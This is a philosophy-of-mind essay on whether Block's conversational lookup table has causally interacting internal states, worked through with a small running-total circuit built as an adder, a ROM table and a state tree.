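# Does a physical lookup table already have interacting internal states?

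## The causal-interaction criterion and the objection from real hardware

In the philosophy of mind, a lookup table is a device that stores a reply for each possible history of inputs and retrieves it when that history occurs. A multiplication table is similar but much simpler. A child who reads 56 off it for seven times eight has not multiplied anything. Philosophers became interested in much larger tables because a big enough one could, in principle, hold a conversation as well as a person does. Most of them think that such a device would not be thinking. A common explanation is that thought needs internal states that act on one another, and a lookup table only retrieves stored replies.

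That explanation is either wrong or incomplete, because a working lookup table has interacting internal states. The circuits it uses to take in the question, keep track of the conversation and find the reply constantly affect one another's states.

### Block's machine

The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was criticizing the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He restated the idea as a definition: intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

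Because English has finitely many typable letter strings, the set of sentence strings that a typist could get through in an hour is finite, though enormous. In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers goes through this set and keeps the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party makes sense. (Block suggests that they imagine how his Aunt Bertha would answer.) They record these strings on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues for the hour.

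The machine doesn't need the random choice, and a second version has just one reply to each remark. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the index can then leave out the machine's own remarks, because the interrogator's remarks already determine them. In his example, the interrogator has typed "It's so sunny today" and then "Yes, I lied", and the table's reply for that history is "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" Each row of the table consists of a history and the reply stored for it.

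Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. But Block adds in a note that a machine of the same design produced by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, would be just as unintelligent. So the machine's lack of intelligence must come from what happens inside it between question and answer.

### What the table is missing

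Block says little about the nature of this fault. He says the machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, and that richness perhaps has something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning. He wishes he could say more, but he doesn't think he needs to, because one can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a theory of life to replace it. This is a fair way to refute behaviourism, but it doesn't help much in working out which other machines share the fault. The note about the cosmic accident adds only that the processing is "of the most elementary sort".

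In another, more definite note, Block discusses a different device, a robot whose computer or tiny human operator uses a description of someone's psychology to deduce what that person would say. He allows that some symbol-manipulating systems with little operators inside them are intelligent, but claims that this one is not, because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among our mental states. Taken literally, this requirement is too strict by Block's own standards. Earlier in the paper, he imagines Martians who behave as humans do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be crude human chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. So a weaker condition than copying human causal relations must be enough for intelligence.

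The same paper contains a better starting point, which Block credits to the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. On this view, intelligence is the second-order property of having other mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that change in certain ways because of changes in one another and in sensory input. For example, if someone believes that the shop closes at six and sees that it is 5:50, the belief and the perception together cause a desire to leave at once.

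Block brings this idea in while discussing behaviourism and does not turn it on his machine. Turning it on the machine takes a small change. To ask whether a table has beliefs that alter one another is already to ask whether it has a mind, which is the thing in dispute, so a usable test has to drop the word "mental". What remains is the causal-interaction criterion:

> A system thinks only if its behaviour comes from internal states that causally affect one another in the right way.

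This condition is necessary for thinking, but a system that meets it may still not think. Views of this kind are popular. Pelczar, who rejects them, reports in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that mainstream functionalists (philosophers who hold that a mind depends on the right internal organisation, including all the wiring between the senses and the muscles) agree that the table is mindless. Two of them, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, attribute this to a lack of causal dependencies between the table's earlier and later states.

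### The objection

Dropping "mental" made the criterion usable, and it also let in any internal state whatever. The objection exploits this.

1. To give the right reply, a working table must keep a record of the conversation so far. The memory that holds this record is the history buffer.
2. The table must use the record to find one row among all the others. The circuit that turns the buffer's contents into a signal on exactly one row is the address decoder, and further circuits carry that row's reply to the output.
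3. The states of these circuits are internal states of the table, and they affect one another. A new remark changes the buffer, the buffer drives the decoder, the decoder switches on a row, and the row sets the output.
4. The table's behaviour comes from these states.
5. So a working table meets the causal-interaction criterion as stated.

Supporters of Block's verdict supply the first two premises themselves. The philosopher Robert Kirk, whom McDermott quotes, says that the machine calls for no intelligence, but he also describes its program as recording the typed input so far, matching it against the stored conversations and outputting the next contribution. The third premise comes from ordinary engineering. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, a June 2026 blog post by julianrdcosta, compares two chips that output the products of single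 digits. One is a times table burned into a 100-cell memory, which takes roughly 3,000 transistors. The other computes the products by shifting and adding, which takes roughly 1,500. By a simple count, the table has more interacting parts.

A defender of the criterion can appeal to the phrase "in the right way" and answer that buffers and decoders do interact, but wrongly. That may well be true, but until the defender says what the right way is, the criterion excludes only what its user had already decided to exclude. Without the phrase, almost anything meets the criterion, including a toaster, whose timer releases a catch that cuts the current. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a similar problem in machine learning, where researchers tend to count every causal intermediary between input and output as a "representation", and he repeats Ramsey's complaint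 that a theory of mind built on such a notion is "utterly vacuous".

An early version of the objection appeared in a 2001 email discussion about consciousness rather than thought. Hal Finney wrote that the index into a lookup table presumably carries as much information as a brain does, and that each change in the index is "every bit as causal and dependent upon experience" as a change in the brain. Lee Corbin (2001), in *Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?*, quoted the remark and granted the point about causation. As a counterexample, he described a board of lights that computes each pattern from the one before, then replaced the computation with a mechanical arm that lays down ready-painted patterns in order. Corbin said that this playback would not be conscious. But he admitted that his argument covered only a single recorded sequence and did not rule out consciousness in the complete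 table, with all its branches.

Anders Sandberg (2001), replying the next day, treated the arm as another case of Finney's point. In a passage that Corbin's answer quotes, he wrote that something would have to guide the arm, and that it would need to retain a representation of the complex state. In a further post, Corbin argued that turning a whole state into an address and fetching the next state from there does not mirror "a tight causal computation", in which each small piece moves because of what was at or near the same place a moment earlier. This begins to repair the criterion by considering which states act on which, not just whether any do. It does not explain why we should look at the small pieces rather than the whole state.

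Academic writers have addressed the matter indirectly. McDermott suspects that people dismiss the table because they look at the trivial search program and forget the table as a whole. Pelczar argues that the table's dispositions at any moment do depend on its earlier states, together with the inputs it has received. Both treat their points as reasons to keep open, or even accept, the possibility that the table has a mind. The objection by itself supports less than that, since it removes one reason for denying that the table thinks without giving a positive reason for saying that it does.

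### Grain, states and interventions

Corbin's contrast between small pieces and a whole state is a contrast of grain, which means how finely a description divides a system into parts and states. At one grain, for example, a house's heating system consists of a thermostat switch that is open or closed, a boiler that is lit or out, and a radiator that is hot or cold. The state of each part is a component state. The three component states at a given moment, treated as a single item, form a total state. Three two-way parts allow eight total states, which an engineer could number from 1 to 8.

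We can now describe the same winter morning in two ways. In terms of component states, the closed switch lights the boiler and the boiler heats the radiator. In terms of total states, state 3 is followed by state 4, and state 4 by state 7. Both descriptions are true, but the second mentions no parts that could act on one another, only a sequence of states. At the much finer level of molecules, neighbours push against each other in a brick as much as in a boiler.

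One can find out what acts on what by setting one internal state by hand, leaving the rest alone and seeing what changes afterwards. Holding a thermostat switch closed on a mild day lights the boiler, but warming the radiator with a hairdryer does not. Yetman recommends the same procedure for language models, altering an internal state and checking whether the behaviour changes in a way that suits the state's supposed content. The procedure can't be applied to total states, because changing any part replaces the whole state and leaves nothing to hold fixed.

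Whether the lookup table has interacting internal states therefore depends on how finely we describe it. Many parts interact if we describe the buffer bit by bit and the decoder gate by gate, but none do if we treat the entire conversation as one item that selects one reply. The brain also looks like one item after another if we describe only its total states. Someone who says that brains have interacting states and tables do not may just be comparing a fine description of the brain with a coarse description of the table.

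### Why the size of the table does not settle the matter

Nobody will ever build Block's machine, because it would have to store far too many conversations. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour's talk. McDermott assumes inputs of up to 500 characters and a vocabulary of 10,000 common words plus a few invented ones. He gets about 3.3 × 10^367 possible inputs at a single turn and about 10^17,500 nodes for fifty exchanges. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a minute unit used in physics.

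Block replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one possible counterexample refutes such a claim, whether or not the laws of physics allow anyone to build it. The same dispute arose again in 2026. Erik Hoel had used lookup tables to argue against the consciousness of language models. The blog post with the two chips objects that a table has no input-output behaviour until some hardware implements it, and that no hardware could. Hoel replied that his substitutions never had to be physically constructible.

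Hoel and Block are right about size. But appealing to logical possibility doesn't remove the buffer and the decoder. A bare list of histories and replies is an abstract object that doesn't reply to anyone, so it is no counterexample to the claim that whatever can reply sensibly is intelligent. Anything that does reply, in this universe or in one with infinitely divisible matter, must somehow retain the conversation and arrive at one reply out of the whole stock. Perhaps in some possible world a brute law of nature ties each complete history directly to an output, with no process in between, but Block did not describe that world, since his machine searches a tape.

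### What a repaired criterion has to deliver

A repaired criterion should fail the lookup table and pass both the brain and the neural network, but these three verdicts are not equally secure. Any test that excludes the brain is wrong. The verdict on the table has wide support, and even McDermott, who resists it, says that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees. However, not everyone who shares the verdict bases it on the table's inner workings. *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), a reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence. If that is correct, a causal criterion is unnecessary.

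The verdict on networks is the most open to challenge, although passing the criterion does not imply that a network thinks. Yetman's case for separating language models from tables rests partly on generalisation. A table gives back only what someone put in, so a times table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. By contrast, a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, with a quarter of the game tree missing from its training data, still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on ordinary games. This counts against the idea that the network had merely memorised its training games, but it does not separate the network from a table of Block's kind, which already has a row for every position. The difference between those two has to lie in their internal workings. This fits the conclusion of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), which starts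 from the hypothesis that language models are like Block's machine and finds that getting beyond that hypothesis depends on careful study of how the models learn and of their internal mechanisms.

The choice of grain also needs a reason that someone could state and apply without first knowing which of the systems is the table. Otherwise, anyone can get the three verdicts by stipulation, describing the table in total states and the other two systems in component states. Block objected to a similar move when others proposed to save the Turing-test definition by adding a clause against exponential search. He argued that an exclusion made to fit one counterexample gives no assurance about the next.

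## A small lookup table built from memory circuits

A fair comparison needs a lookup table small enough for us to name every part. The running-total device receives a number from 0 to 3 on each of three turns. After each number, it outputs the remainder when the total so far is divided by 4. If someone enters 1, 3 and 2, the totals are 1, 4 and 6, so the device outputs 1, 0 and 2.

There are 4 possible histories after one turn, 16 after two and 64 after three, or 84 in all. An engineer can build the device as an adder that computes each total from the previous one, or as a lookup table with 84 rows. The digital design lecture *Finite State Machines*, from Computation Structures, calls two machines equivalent when every sequence of inputs yields identical outputs from both. The adder and the table are equivalent in this sense, so a user could not tell them apart, and any difference that matters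 to the causal-interaction criterion must be inside the device.

### The device as an adder

Both machines represent the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 as the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The right (low) bit counts ones and the left (high) bit counts twos. The adder needs two kinds of gate, which are small circuits that turn input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 only if exactly one input is 1.

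The adder keeps the current total in two stored bits, which start at 00. When a number arrives, four gates produce the new total:

- An XOR gate combines the low bit of the total with the low bit of the number. The result is the new low bit.
- An AND gate looks at the same two low bits. If both are 1, it sends a carry to the high side, since two ones make a two.
- Two XOR gates combine the high bit of the total, the high bit of the number and the carry. The result is the new high bit.

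The circuit discards any carry out of the high bit, which is equivalent to keeping the remainder after division by 4. It then replaces the old total with the new one and outputs it as the reply. *A Binary Adder*, from All About Circuits' online electronics textbook, describes the rules of addition as "intrinsic to the hard-wired logic" of such a circuit. In this circuit, the low bit affects the high bit through the carry.

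### The device as a table

The table needs a history buffer, a turn counter, an address decoder and the rows themselves.

The buffer can be a shift register. *Registers* (Lumetta, 2012) describes the simplest kind as a chain of one-bit storage cells in which each cell's output feeds the next cell's input. At every clock tick, each cell takes the bit from the cell before it. Two chains of three cells, side by side, hold three two-bit numbers. A new number goes into the first slot and pushes the earlier ones along. Two more cells count the turns, so the machine has eight changing bits, which together form the address of a row.

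The counter is there because the empty slots contain zeros, so without it the history "0" would look the same as "0, 0". A builder who just copies in one reply per history needs the counter to tell these apart. The builder could drop it and manage with 64 rows, but only by using the fact that an extra zero doesn't change a running total.

The rows are stored in a read-only memory, or ROM, whose contents stay fixed while the machine runs. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains how one works. A decoder takes K input bits and turns on exactly one of its 2^K output lines. Each line acts like the output of an AND gate that responds to only one pattern of bits. The lines run across a grid, with a vertical wire for each bit of the reply. Where a row should hold a 1, the builder puts a working switch that connects the vertical wire to ground when the row's line comes on. An inverter at the end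 of the wire turns the low voltage into a 1. Where there is no working switch, the reply bit is 0.

The lecture's example is an adder in table form, with three input bits and eight rows. The running-total table has eight input bits, so its decoder has 256 possible lines, of which 84 lead to stored replies. The other 172 belong to addresses that never occur, such as a first turn with numbers already in the second and third slots. Each reply takes two bits, so the 84 replies take 168 bits in total.

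### One conversation in both machines

Here is what happens when someone enters 1, 3 and 2. The address starts with the turn counter, followed by the three slots with the newest number on the left. The row number is the address read as a binary number.

| Number entered | Table's address | Row | Adder's old total | Carry | Reply from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (01) | 01 · 01 00 00 | 80 | 00 | 0 | 1 (01) |
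| 3 (11) | 10 · 11 01 00 | 180 | 01 | 1 | 0 (00) |
| 2 (10) | 11 · 10 11 01 | 237 | 00 | 0 | 2 (10) |

On the second turn, the adder holds 01 and receives 11. Both low bits are 1, so the new low bit is 0 and the AND gate sends a carry. On the high side, two XOR gates combine 0, 1 and the carry to give 0. In the table, the 3 enters the first slot, the 1 moves to the second slot and the counter goes from 01 to 10. The decoder turns off line 80 and turns on line 180. That row has no working switches, so the reply is 00.

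By the third turn, the adder has no trace of how it reached zero. It would be in the same state after 2 and 2, or after 0 and 0. The table still has the whole history. Computation Structures presents the same choice with a combination lock that opens after the bits 0-1-1-0. One design stores the last four bits in a shift register and compares them with the combination. The other tracks only how much of the combination has been entered correctly so far, and five states are enough for that.

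### Everything that acts on something else

The complete list of interactions inside the table is short:

1. The incoming number sets the first slot of the buffer.
2. The first slot sets the second, and the second sets the third.
3. The low bit of the turn counter flips on every turn, and whenever it goes from 1 to 0 it flips the high bit too.
4. Each storage cell acts on itself. Another lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows how a loop from a cell's output back to its input holds the bit in place.
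5. All eight cells act on the decoder, which turns on one line and keeps the rest off.
6. The line that is on closes the switches in its row, and these set the output wires.

So the objection is right at this level of detail, because the table's behaviour comes from internal states that affect one another. The carry doesn't distinguish the adder from the lookup table, because the table's turn counter also contains an adder. Course notes from the University of San Francisco (2026) describe a counter built from a register and an adder, and the turn counter is a small version of this. Its low bit acts on its high bit through a carry, though it adds up turns instead of the numbers that the user enters.

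A defender of the criterion might object to counting the decoder lines as states, and the objection has some basis in engineering usage. In lecture notes from NYU, a ROM has no state because, after manufacture, its output depends only on its input. By this standard, only the eight cells in the buffer and counter have states. That shortens the list but leaves items 2 and 3, which are about exactly those cells.

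The buffer also affects the reply systematically. Suppose the user enters 1, and an engineer then changes the 1 in the buffer to a 2. If the user now enters 3, the table replies 1, the correct answer for 2 and 3. Changing the adder's stored total from 1 to 2 has the same result. So the buffer of a lookup table passes the test that Yetman recommends for the internal states of language models.

The same argument applies to a full-size table. McDermott describes how an engineer would put the conversational table on a chip, again using bits to store the current state and circuits to combine those bits with the next input. He estimates that the state would need only about 50,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes, despite the enormous number of possible conversations. A critic of the criterion could therefore still point to thousands of component states.

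### Rewriting one row

If both machines have interacting parts, they may differ in how far the effects of a change spread. Row 180 holds the reply to the history 1, 3. Suppose an engineer replaces the 0 stored there with a 3. The table now gives the wrong reply to that history and the right reply to the other 83. Even if the conversation continues with a 2, the next reply is correct, because it comes from row 237.

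Now suppose the engineer cuts the carry wire in the adder, so that the high side always receives a 0. The adder then replies wrongly whenever two or three of the numbers so far are odd. For example, it replies 2 to the history 1, 3. The errors occur in 4 of the two-turn histories and 32 of the three-turn ones, so the single cut makes 36 of the 84 replies wrong.

The engineer's two changes aren't comparable, because one edited a stored reply in the table and the other damaged working circuitry in the adder. They therefore don't show that only the adder's parts depend on one another. For a like-for-like comparison, the engineer would need to cut a wire in the table too, such as the one that carries the low bit of the newest number to the decoder. The decoder then reads every 3 in the newest position as a 2 and every 1 as a 0. All 42 histories that end in an odd number get the wrong reply, more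 than the cut carry affected.

The table still differs from the adder in having 84 parts that each matter to a single history. The adder has none, since every gate takes part in every turn. But this difference follows from the definition of a lookup table: each history has its own stored reply, so changing one stored reply changes the answer to one history. The one-row edit is a reliable way to find out that a machine is a lookup table, but it doesn't tell us why a lookup table could not think. One could also attach a small memory to the adder that overrides its reply to the history 1, 3. The combined machine would then have a part that matters to only one history, and the adder underneath would go on adding as before.

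The edit test also gives a different result for a memory that stores steps instead of histories. Computation Structures describes a general recipe for such a machine, in which a ROM takes the current state and the new input and outputs the next state. A running-total machine built this way keeps the adder's two stored bits but replaces its four gates with a ROM of 16 rows, one for each combination of an old total and a new number. If the engineer changes the row for total 1 and number 3 from 0 to 2, nine of the 84 replies change: the reply to the history 1, 3; the replies to the four longer histories that begin with 1, 3; and the replies to four other histories in which the total is 1 after the second turn and the next number is 3.

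The IBM 1620, a commercial computer, worked this way. It added by referring to a table of 100 digits in positions 00300 to 00399 of its memory (IBM, 1965). Position 00375 held the answer to 7 + 5, a 2 with a flag that signaled a carry. Programs could access these positions, and the manual warns that altering them can cause incorrect arithmetic. If the digit for 7 + 5 were wrong, the machine would give wrong answers to 17 + 25, 47 + 85 and every other sum with those digits in the units column. The machine used the same few entries repeatedly to work out replies that nobody had stored, so its addition table is not a lookup table in the sense of one ready-made reply per history.

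### Feedback

The adder starts each turn from its previous output. In the running-total table, no wire leads from the output back to the buffer, so earlier outputs don't affect later ones. The interaction the table lacks may therefore be feedback from one output to the next.

But Block's original machine has such feedback. Suppose the interrogator types "How are you?" and the machine's stored conversations allow both "Fine" and "Terrible". The machine picks "Terrible" at random. When the interrogator types "Why?", a sensible answer depends on which word the machine used. The machine therefore has to record its own reply and search for conversations that begin with all three remarks, so each retrieval affects the next.

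McDermott pointed out that the version with only one stored reply to each remark does not need this record. The two versions differ in a random choice and the memory needed to keep track of it. If a lookup table failed to think because it lacked feedback between replies, adding the random choice would supply that feedback. It is hard to believe that choosing its replies at random brings a machine any closer to thinking. Block treats the two designs alike. He recommends the version with fixed replies, which he describes as a search through a tree, because it takes less storage, and he adds that it "is no more intelligent".

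The adder can also lose its feedback without becoming a table. The new circuit keeps the three-slot buffer, with zeros in the empty slots, and connects it to eight gates that add all three numbers afresh on every turn. No reply influences a later one, but the circuit still calculates each total, with carries passing from the low bits to the high bits, and stores no replies. So a calculating circuit doesn't need feedback between replies, though a table can have it.

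At the level of gates, feedback is even less useful for telling the machines apart. According to the notes from the University of San Francisco, a circuit without feedback responds only to its present inputs, and wiring an output back to an earlier gate lets it hold a value. Every cell in the table's buffer contains such a loop. Anything built from these circuits that can remember what the user said a moment ago contains feedback somewhere.

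### Circuits that would suit any contents

Engineers speak of the two designs as different in kind. All About Circuits' *Look-up Tables* says that an adder built from gates "processes" its input bits, whereas a ROM "simply remembers" the outputs. The chapter bases this distinction on how the function is changed. A gate circuit's function depends on how its gates are wired together, whereas a ROM's depends only on its stored data and can be changed without rewiring.

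Suppose someone replaces the 84 replies in the running-total table with 84 telephone numbers. The rows must be wider, because a telephone number takes up more than two bits, but the buffer, the counter and the decoder can stay the same. Entering 1 and then 3 still turns on line 180, which now outputs a telephone number. MIT OpenCourseWare describes the ROM as a strategy that "ignores the structure" of the function it implements. Its size and layout depend only on the number of inputs and outputs.

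Even with two-bit replies, there are 4^84 (about 4 × 10^50) ways to fill the 84 rows, one of which gives the running total every time. The buffer and decoder behave identically in all of them, so their interactions cannot explain why this device gives totals. They explain only why it gives the reply stored for the current history. The adder's carry, by contrast, helps explain why the totals are right, because cutting the carry wire would make the adder compute something else.

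This is a better candidate for "the right way" than local edits or feedback. It accepts every interaction on the list but sets them aside because they would all be there, along with the carry in the turn counter, if the machine were a telephone directory. The same reasoning applies to the buffer's success in Yetman's test. Changing a 1 in the buffer to a 2 produced a sensible total because the rows contained sensible totals. In the directory, the same change would bring up someone else's telephone number.

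A circuit can count as "specific to the task" even if it has other uses. The adder could also track which way a robot is facing after a series of quarter turns, since four quarter turns bring it back to where it started. The gates suit this job because turning and adding have the same structure. A decoder also suits both jobs, but it suits 84 replies with no pattern equally well.

A more serious difficulty is that the circuits of a general-purpose processor don't depend on the contents of its memory either. According to IBM's manual, the 1620 stores its instructions in memory as 12-digit numbers. Two digits specify the operation and the other ten give two addresses. The circuits that fetch an instruction, decode it and access the addresses are the same for every program. If circuits that work with any contents cannot contribute to thinking, then no program on an ordinary computer meets the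 criterion. That would exclude any neural network run on such a machine, even though the criterion was meant to include neural networks.

Unlike most computers, the 1620 had no ordinary adding circuit. Columbia University's history of computing records that its nickname was CADET, for "Can't Add Doesn't Even Try". But a 1620 that kept a running total would store the total in memory, add each new number to it digit by digit and use the result the next time. This interaction is specific to adding, even though the machine's circuits are the same whatever program it runs.

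This suggests a way to repair the proposal. One can load the machine, run it, and ask which dependencies among its internal states would be different with other contents, rather than whether it contains circuits that suit any contents. The 1620 passes this test because a different program would make different positions in memory depend on one another. The 16-row version of the running-total device also passes, because its rows supply the next stored total and so help determine which row comes next. The 84-row table fails because its contents affect only the output wires. The same histories lead to the same states in the buffer, the counter and the decoder, whatever the rows hold.

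Block's random-choice machine shows that the repaired test is still not quite right. If the machine records the text of its own replies, the contents of the rows enter the buffer and influence later searches, so it technically passes. If it instead records each random choice as a number, such as "second of five", the contents make no difference inside the machine and it fails. The two versions could hold the same conversations, and whether a machine thinks should not depend on how it records a random choice. So the test has to cover what the dependence on contents does for the machine as well as whether there is any.

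Loading the machine first also makes the grain of the description matter again. In the 1620, the running total is a few digits in magnetic storage, and an hour later the same storage positions may hold part of an address or somebody's name. A description of the processor's permanent parts includes core storage and registers but not the total. To find the interaction specific to adding, one has to treat the total as a component of the machine while the program runs.

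## The same table as a tree with a marker for the current position

Philosophers who write about lookup tables usually picture a tree of possible conversations and seldom mention buffers or decoders. The conversation starts at the root, each thing the user might say leads along its own branch, and the machine only has to keep track of the point it has reached. Block offers this picture as a variant of his tape. It makes the table look much less active than the circuits did, because only the marker for the current position changes.

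### The running-total device as a tree

Each point in the tree is a node. The running-total device has 85 nodes, one for each of its 84 histories and one for the start. Exactly one node is active at any moment.

Pelczar explains how such a machine works by imagining an Excel workbook. Each sheet has three columns, for the input, the matching output and the number of the sheet to open next. The computer finds the input on the open sheet, sends the output and opens the next sheet. The running-total device would need 21 sheets with four lines each. The other 64 nodes need no sheets because the conversation ends there.

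The marker needs seven bits, since six bits can distinguish only 64 nodes. The buffer and turn counter took eight bits for the same job. Suppose an engineer numbers the start 0 and then numbers the other nodes level by level. Entering k at node n then moves the marker to node 4n + 1 + k. When someone enters 1, 3 and 2, the marker goes from 0 to 2, then 12, then 51, and the device replies 1, 0 and 2 as before.

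### "Written down in advance"

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) give the fullest account of what is wrong with such a machine in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their textbook on the philosophy of mind. They begin with a chess player who follows a chart, prepared by grandmasters, that gives a good reply to every possible move. The player makes good moves without being good at chess. They then imagine a chart for a man called Jones that lists every pattern of stimulation that could reach the surface of his body over 150 years, along with the response he would make. Jones's "Blockhead twin" is a body like his with this chart on a chip inside it. The twin would behave exactly as Jones does, but they think it would have no thoughts.

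They object to Blockhead because its responses are "mostly written down in advance", not because everything it does is determined in advance. If determinism is true, everything people do is also determined in advance, and a few random fluctuations would not make anyone more rational. The running-total device shows the difference between replies that are determined and replies that are already written down. When the adder leaves the factory, its replies are as firmly determined as the table's, but no part of the adder contains them yet.

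Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue that it matters that someone has written the responses down, because rationality depends partly on causal history. For example, a belief counts as the belief that if P then Q partly because, together with the belief that P, it tends to cause the belief that Q. Suppose a brain scientist uses a probe to insert the crucial thought in a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers. The proof is no sign of intelligence in the person who announces it, because the thought didn't come from that person's earlier thoughts in the right way.

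Even simple devices have some dependence of this general kind. Whatever enables a sundial to show the time on Monday also largely causes it to do so on Tuesday, so its maker doesn't have to do anything extra for Tuesday. People are more complicated because what we do on Tuesday also depends on what has happened to us and what we have thought about since Monday.

In a lookup tree, by contrast, the builder has to provide Tuesday's responses separately. Suppose one node is active on Monday and an input then makes another node active on Tuesday. The Monday node and the input determine which node is active on Tuesday, but not the responses stored there, which have been on the chip since its manufacture. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by referring the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The first recipe affects what the cook does next, but not the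 contents of the second. If the cook instead made gravy from the juices in the roasting tin, a burnt duck would spoil the gravy.

We can call these two kinds of dependence selection, in which the past fixes which stored item the machine uses next, and formation, in which the past fixes what that item contains. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson claim that a lookup tree has only selection, and that thought requires formation because the content of our thoughts typically depends on the content of earlier ones. The word "typically" allows for exceptions, such as reciting a memorised phone number, which also retrieves a stored item. Their claim is about thinking in general, which could not consist entirely of such recitals.

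Two contributors to an internet discussion of Block's machine came close to this distinction. The philosopher David Chalmers (1991), in *Turing Test*, suggested that the test might be saved by requiring the mechanism to be "generative" in some sense. Gary Forbis (1991), in *Turing Test*, couldn't decide whether moving along a fixed tree counts as learning. He imagined a tree completed in 1980 that allows for every course history might take. In 1991, the machine's answer to a question about Desert Storm, that year's military campaign against Iraq, changes because events have led it down a particular branch. Forbis was willing to call this learning, although the new answer had been in the tree since 1980.

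### What a chip actually contains

McDermott objects that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe the tree as "inscribed" on a chip, as if the computer were examining a microfiche, which is not how chips work. An engineer would treat the tree as a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of total states and a rule that determines the next state and an output from the present state and the next input. The chip holds only the bits for the present state and a circuit that carries out the rule, so nothing on it has to look like a tree.

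The pattern of bits can be short because each extra bit doubles the number of nodes it can identify. McDermott estimates that 10^17,500 nodes need only about 50,000 bits, although the base-2 logarithm is nearer 58,000. His node count is also a little low, since fifty turns with 10^367 possible inputs each give 10^18,350 nodes, which would need about 61,000 bits. These corrections don't affect his argument, because even 61,000 bits is less than 8 kilobytes.

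The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same point more than twenty years earlier in *Turing Test* (1991), in reply to McDermott. He assumed a conversation of a thousand questions, each containing 1,000 bits of essential information, so a million-bit number would identify the current node. He regarded this number as the machine's memory of the conversation. Unlike Block, he was willing to call a tree that covered a human lifetime as intelligent as a human.

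A compact marker may need a gigantic circuit to compute the next state. McDermott notes that for a random function, the expected number of gates grows exponentially with the number of input bits. With a 58,000-bit marker, the circuit for an arbitrary tree would be so large that replacing the tree with it would hardly help. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) describes a calculation, based on the information capacity of space-time, that puts the longest Turing test a memorising machine could pass at a few seconds.

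But a rule that follows a pattern may need far fewer gates. Even in the running-total tree, the formula 4n + 1 + k lets a small circuit compute the marker's next node. If the engineer had numbered the nodes haphazardly, the device would have to store 84 next-node numbers of seven bits each, or 588 bits, just to move the marker.

McDermott's reply depends on the tree not specifying the circuit. He asks readers to allow that some computer program might have a mind, at least apart from conscious experience. Such a program can go through only finitely many states in an hour, so it is a finite-state machine too, and its possible conversations form a tree. The bits that mark its current position might record that its husband is called Herb, that the topic is the weather and that the other person's name is Pradeep. Or they might be the weights of a neural network, which change during the conversation.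 The circuit that turns one pattern of bits into the next would then be doing the reasoning.

So we can't tell from a tree of total states whether a machine is a table or a thinker, because the tree shows only which state follows which, not how the machine gets from one to the next. This doesn't show that a table with separately stored replies could think. McDermott argues for that in a second argument, by turning a program into a table step by step.

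### Two machines with the same tree

The running-total device lets us check the first argument without assuming that any program thinks. For this check, we need a machine that calculates its replies but has the same tree as the table.

We can build another machine from the table's three-slot buffer and turn counter by storing the totals in the slots instead of the numbers that the user enters. On each turn, the adder's four gates combine the newest total with the new number. The machine shifts the earlier totals along one slot, puts the result in the first slot and outputs it as the reply. After the user enters 1, 3 and 2, the slots contain 2, 0 and 1, with the newest total first. We can call this machine the diary adder because it stores a record of its totals.

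The totals identify the history as completely as the numbers did. The first total is the first number, and subtracting each total from the next one gives the other numbers (adding 4 if the answer is negative). Every history therefore leaves the diary adder in a different state. Its 85 states are connected in the same way as the table's nodes and give the same replies, but it works out each reply when the number arrives instead of choosing from 84 stored replies.

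An engineer who could only replace one total state with another would find no difference between the two machines, because the rule for what follows each state is the same in both.

### Merging histories

Most of the table's 85 nodes are redundant. The total is 0 whether the user enters 1 and 3 or 2 and 2, so the device will give the same replies from then on, and the designer can make both branches lead to one node. Merging all histories of the same length that have the same total leaves 13 nodes, one for the start and four for each turn. A 4-bit marker is then enough. If the designer also ignores the number of turns, which matters only for knowing when to stop, four nodes remain, and the marker is the 2-bit total that the ordinary adder stores.

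This is awkward for Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson. The machine with 85 nodes is their static tree and the diagram with four nodes describes an adder, but the smaller diagram adds nothing resembling formation. In both, the past determines which of a fixed set of nodes is active, and the replies listed at each node never change. If being static in this sense prevents a machine from thinking, the adder has the same defect, and so does anything else with a fixed rule for going from one total state to the next, including a brain if brains follow such a rule.

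Conversations are harder to merge than running totals, because people expect the machine to remember what they said. Moravec observed that nodes could be merged if the machine were allowed to forget some of what it had heard. Suppose a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The branches that follow are nearly the same as those for a judge called Fred or Michio, but the machine can't merge them without forgetting the name.

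McDermott says a programmer would usually put the name in a register, a storage location the machine can read later. The machine then needs only one set of branches for all the names. When the judge asks, it inserts the contents of the register into a stored reply and prints "I haven't forgotten: It's Pradeep." McDermott excludes this technique from his discussion because a table that uses it is no longer exhaustive.

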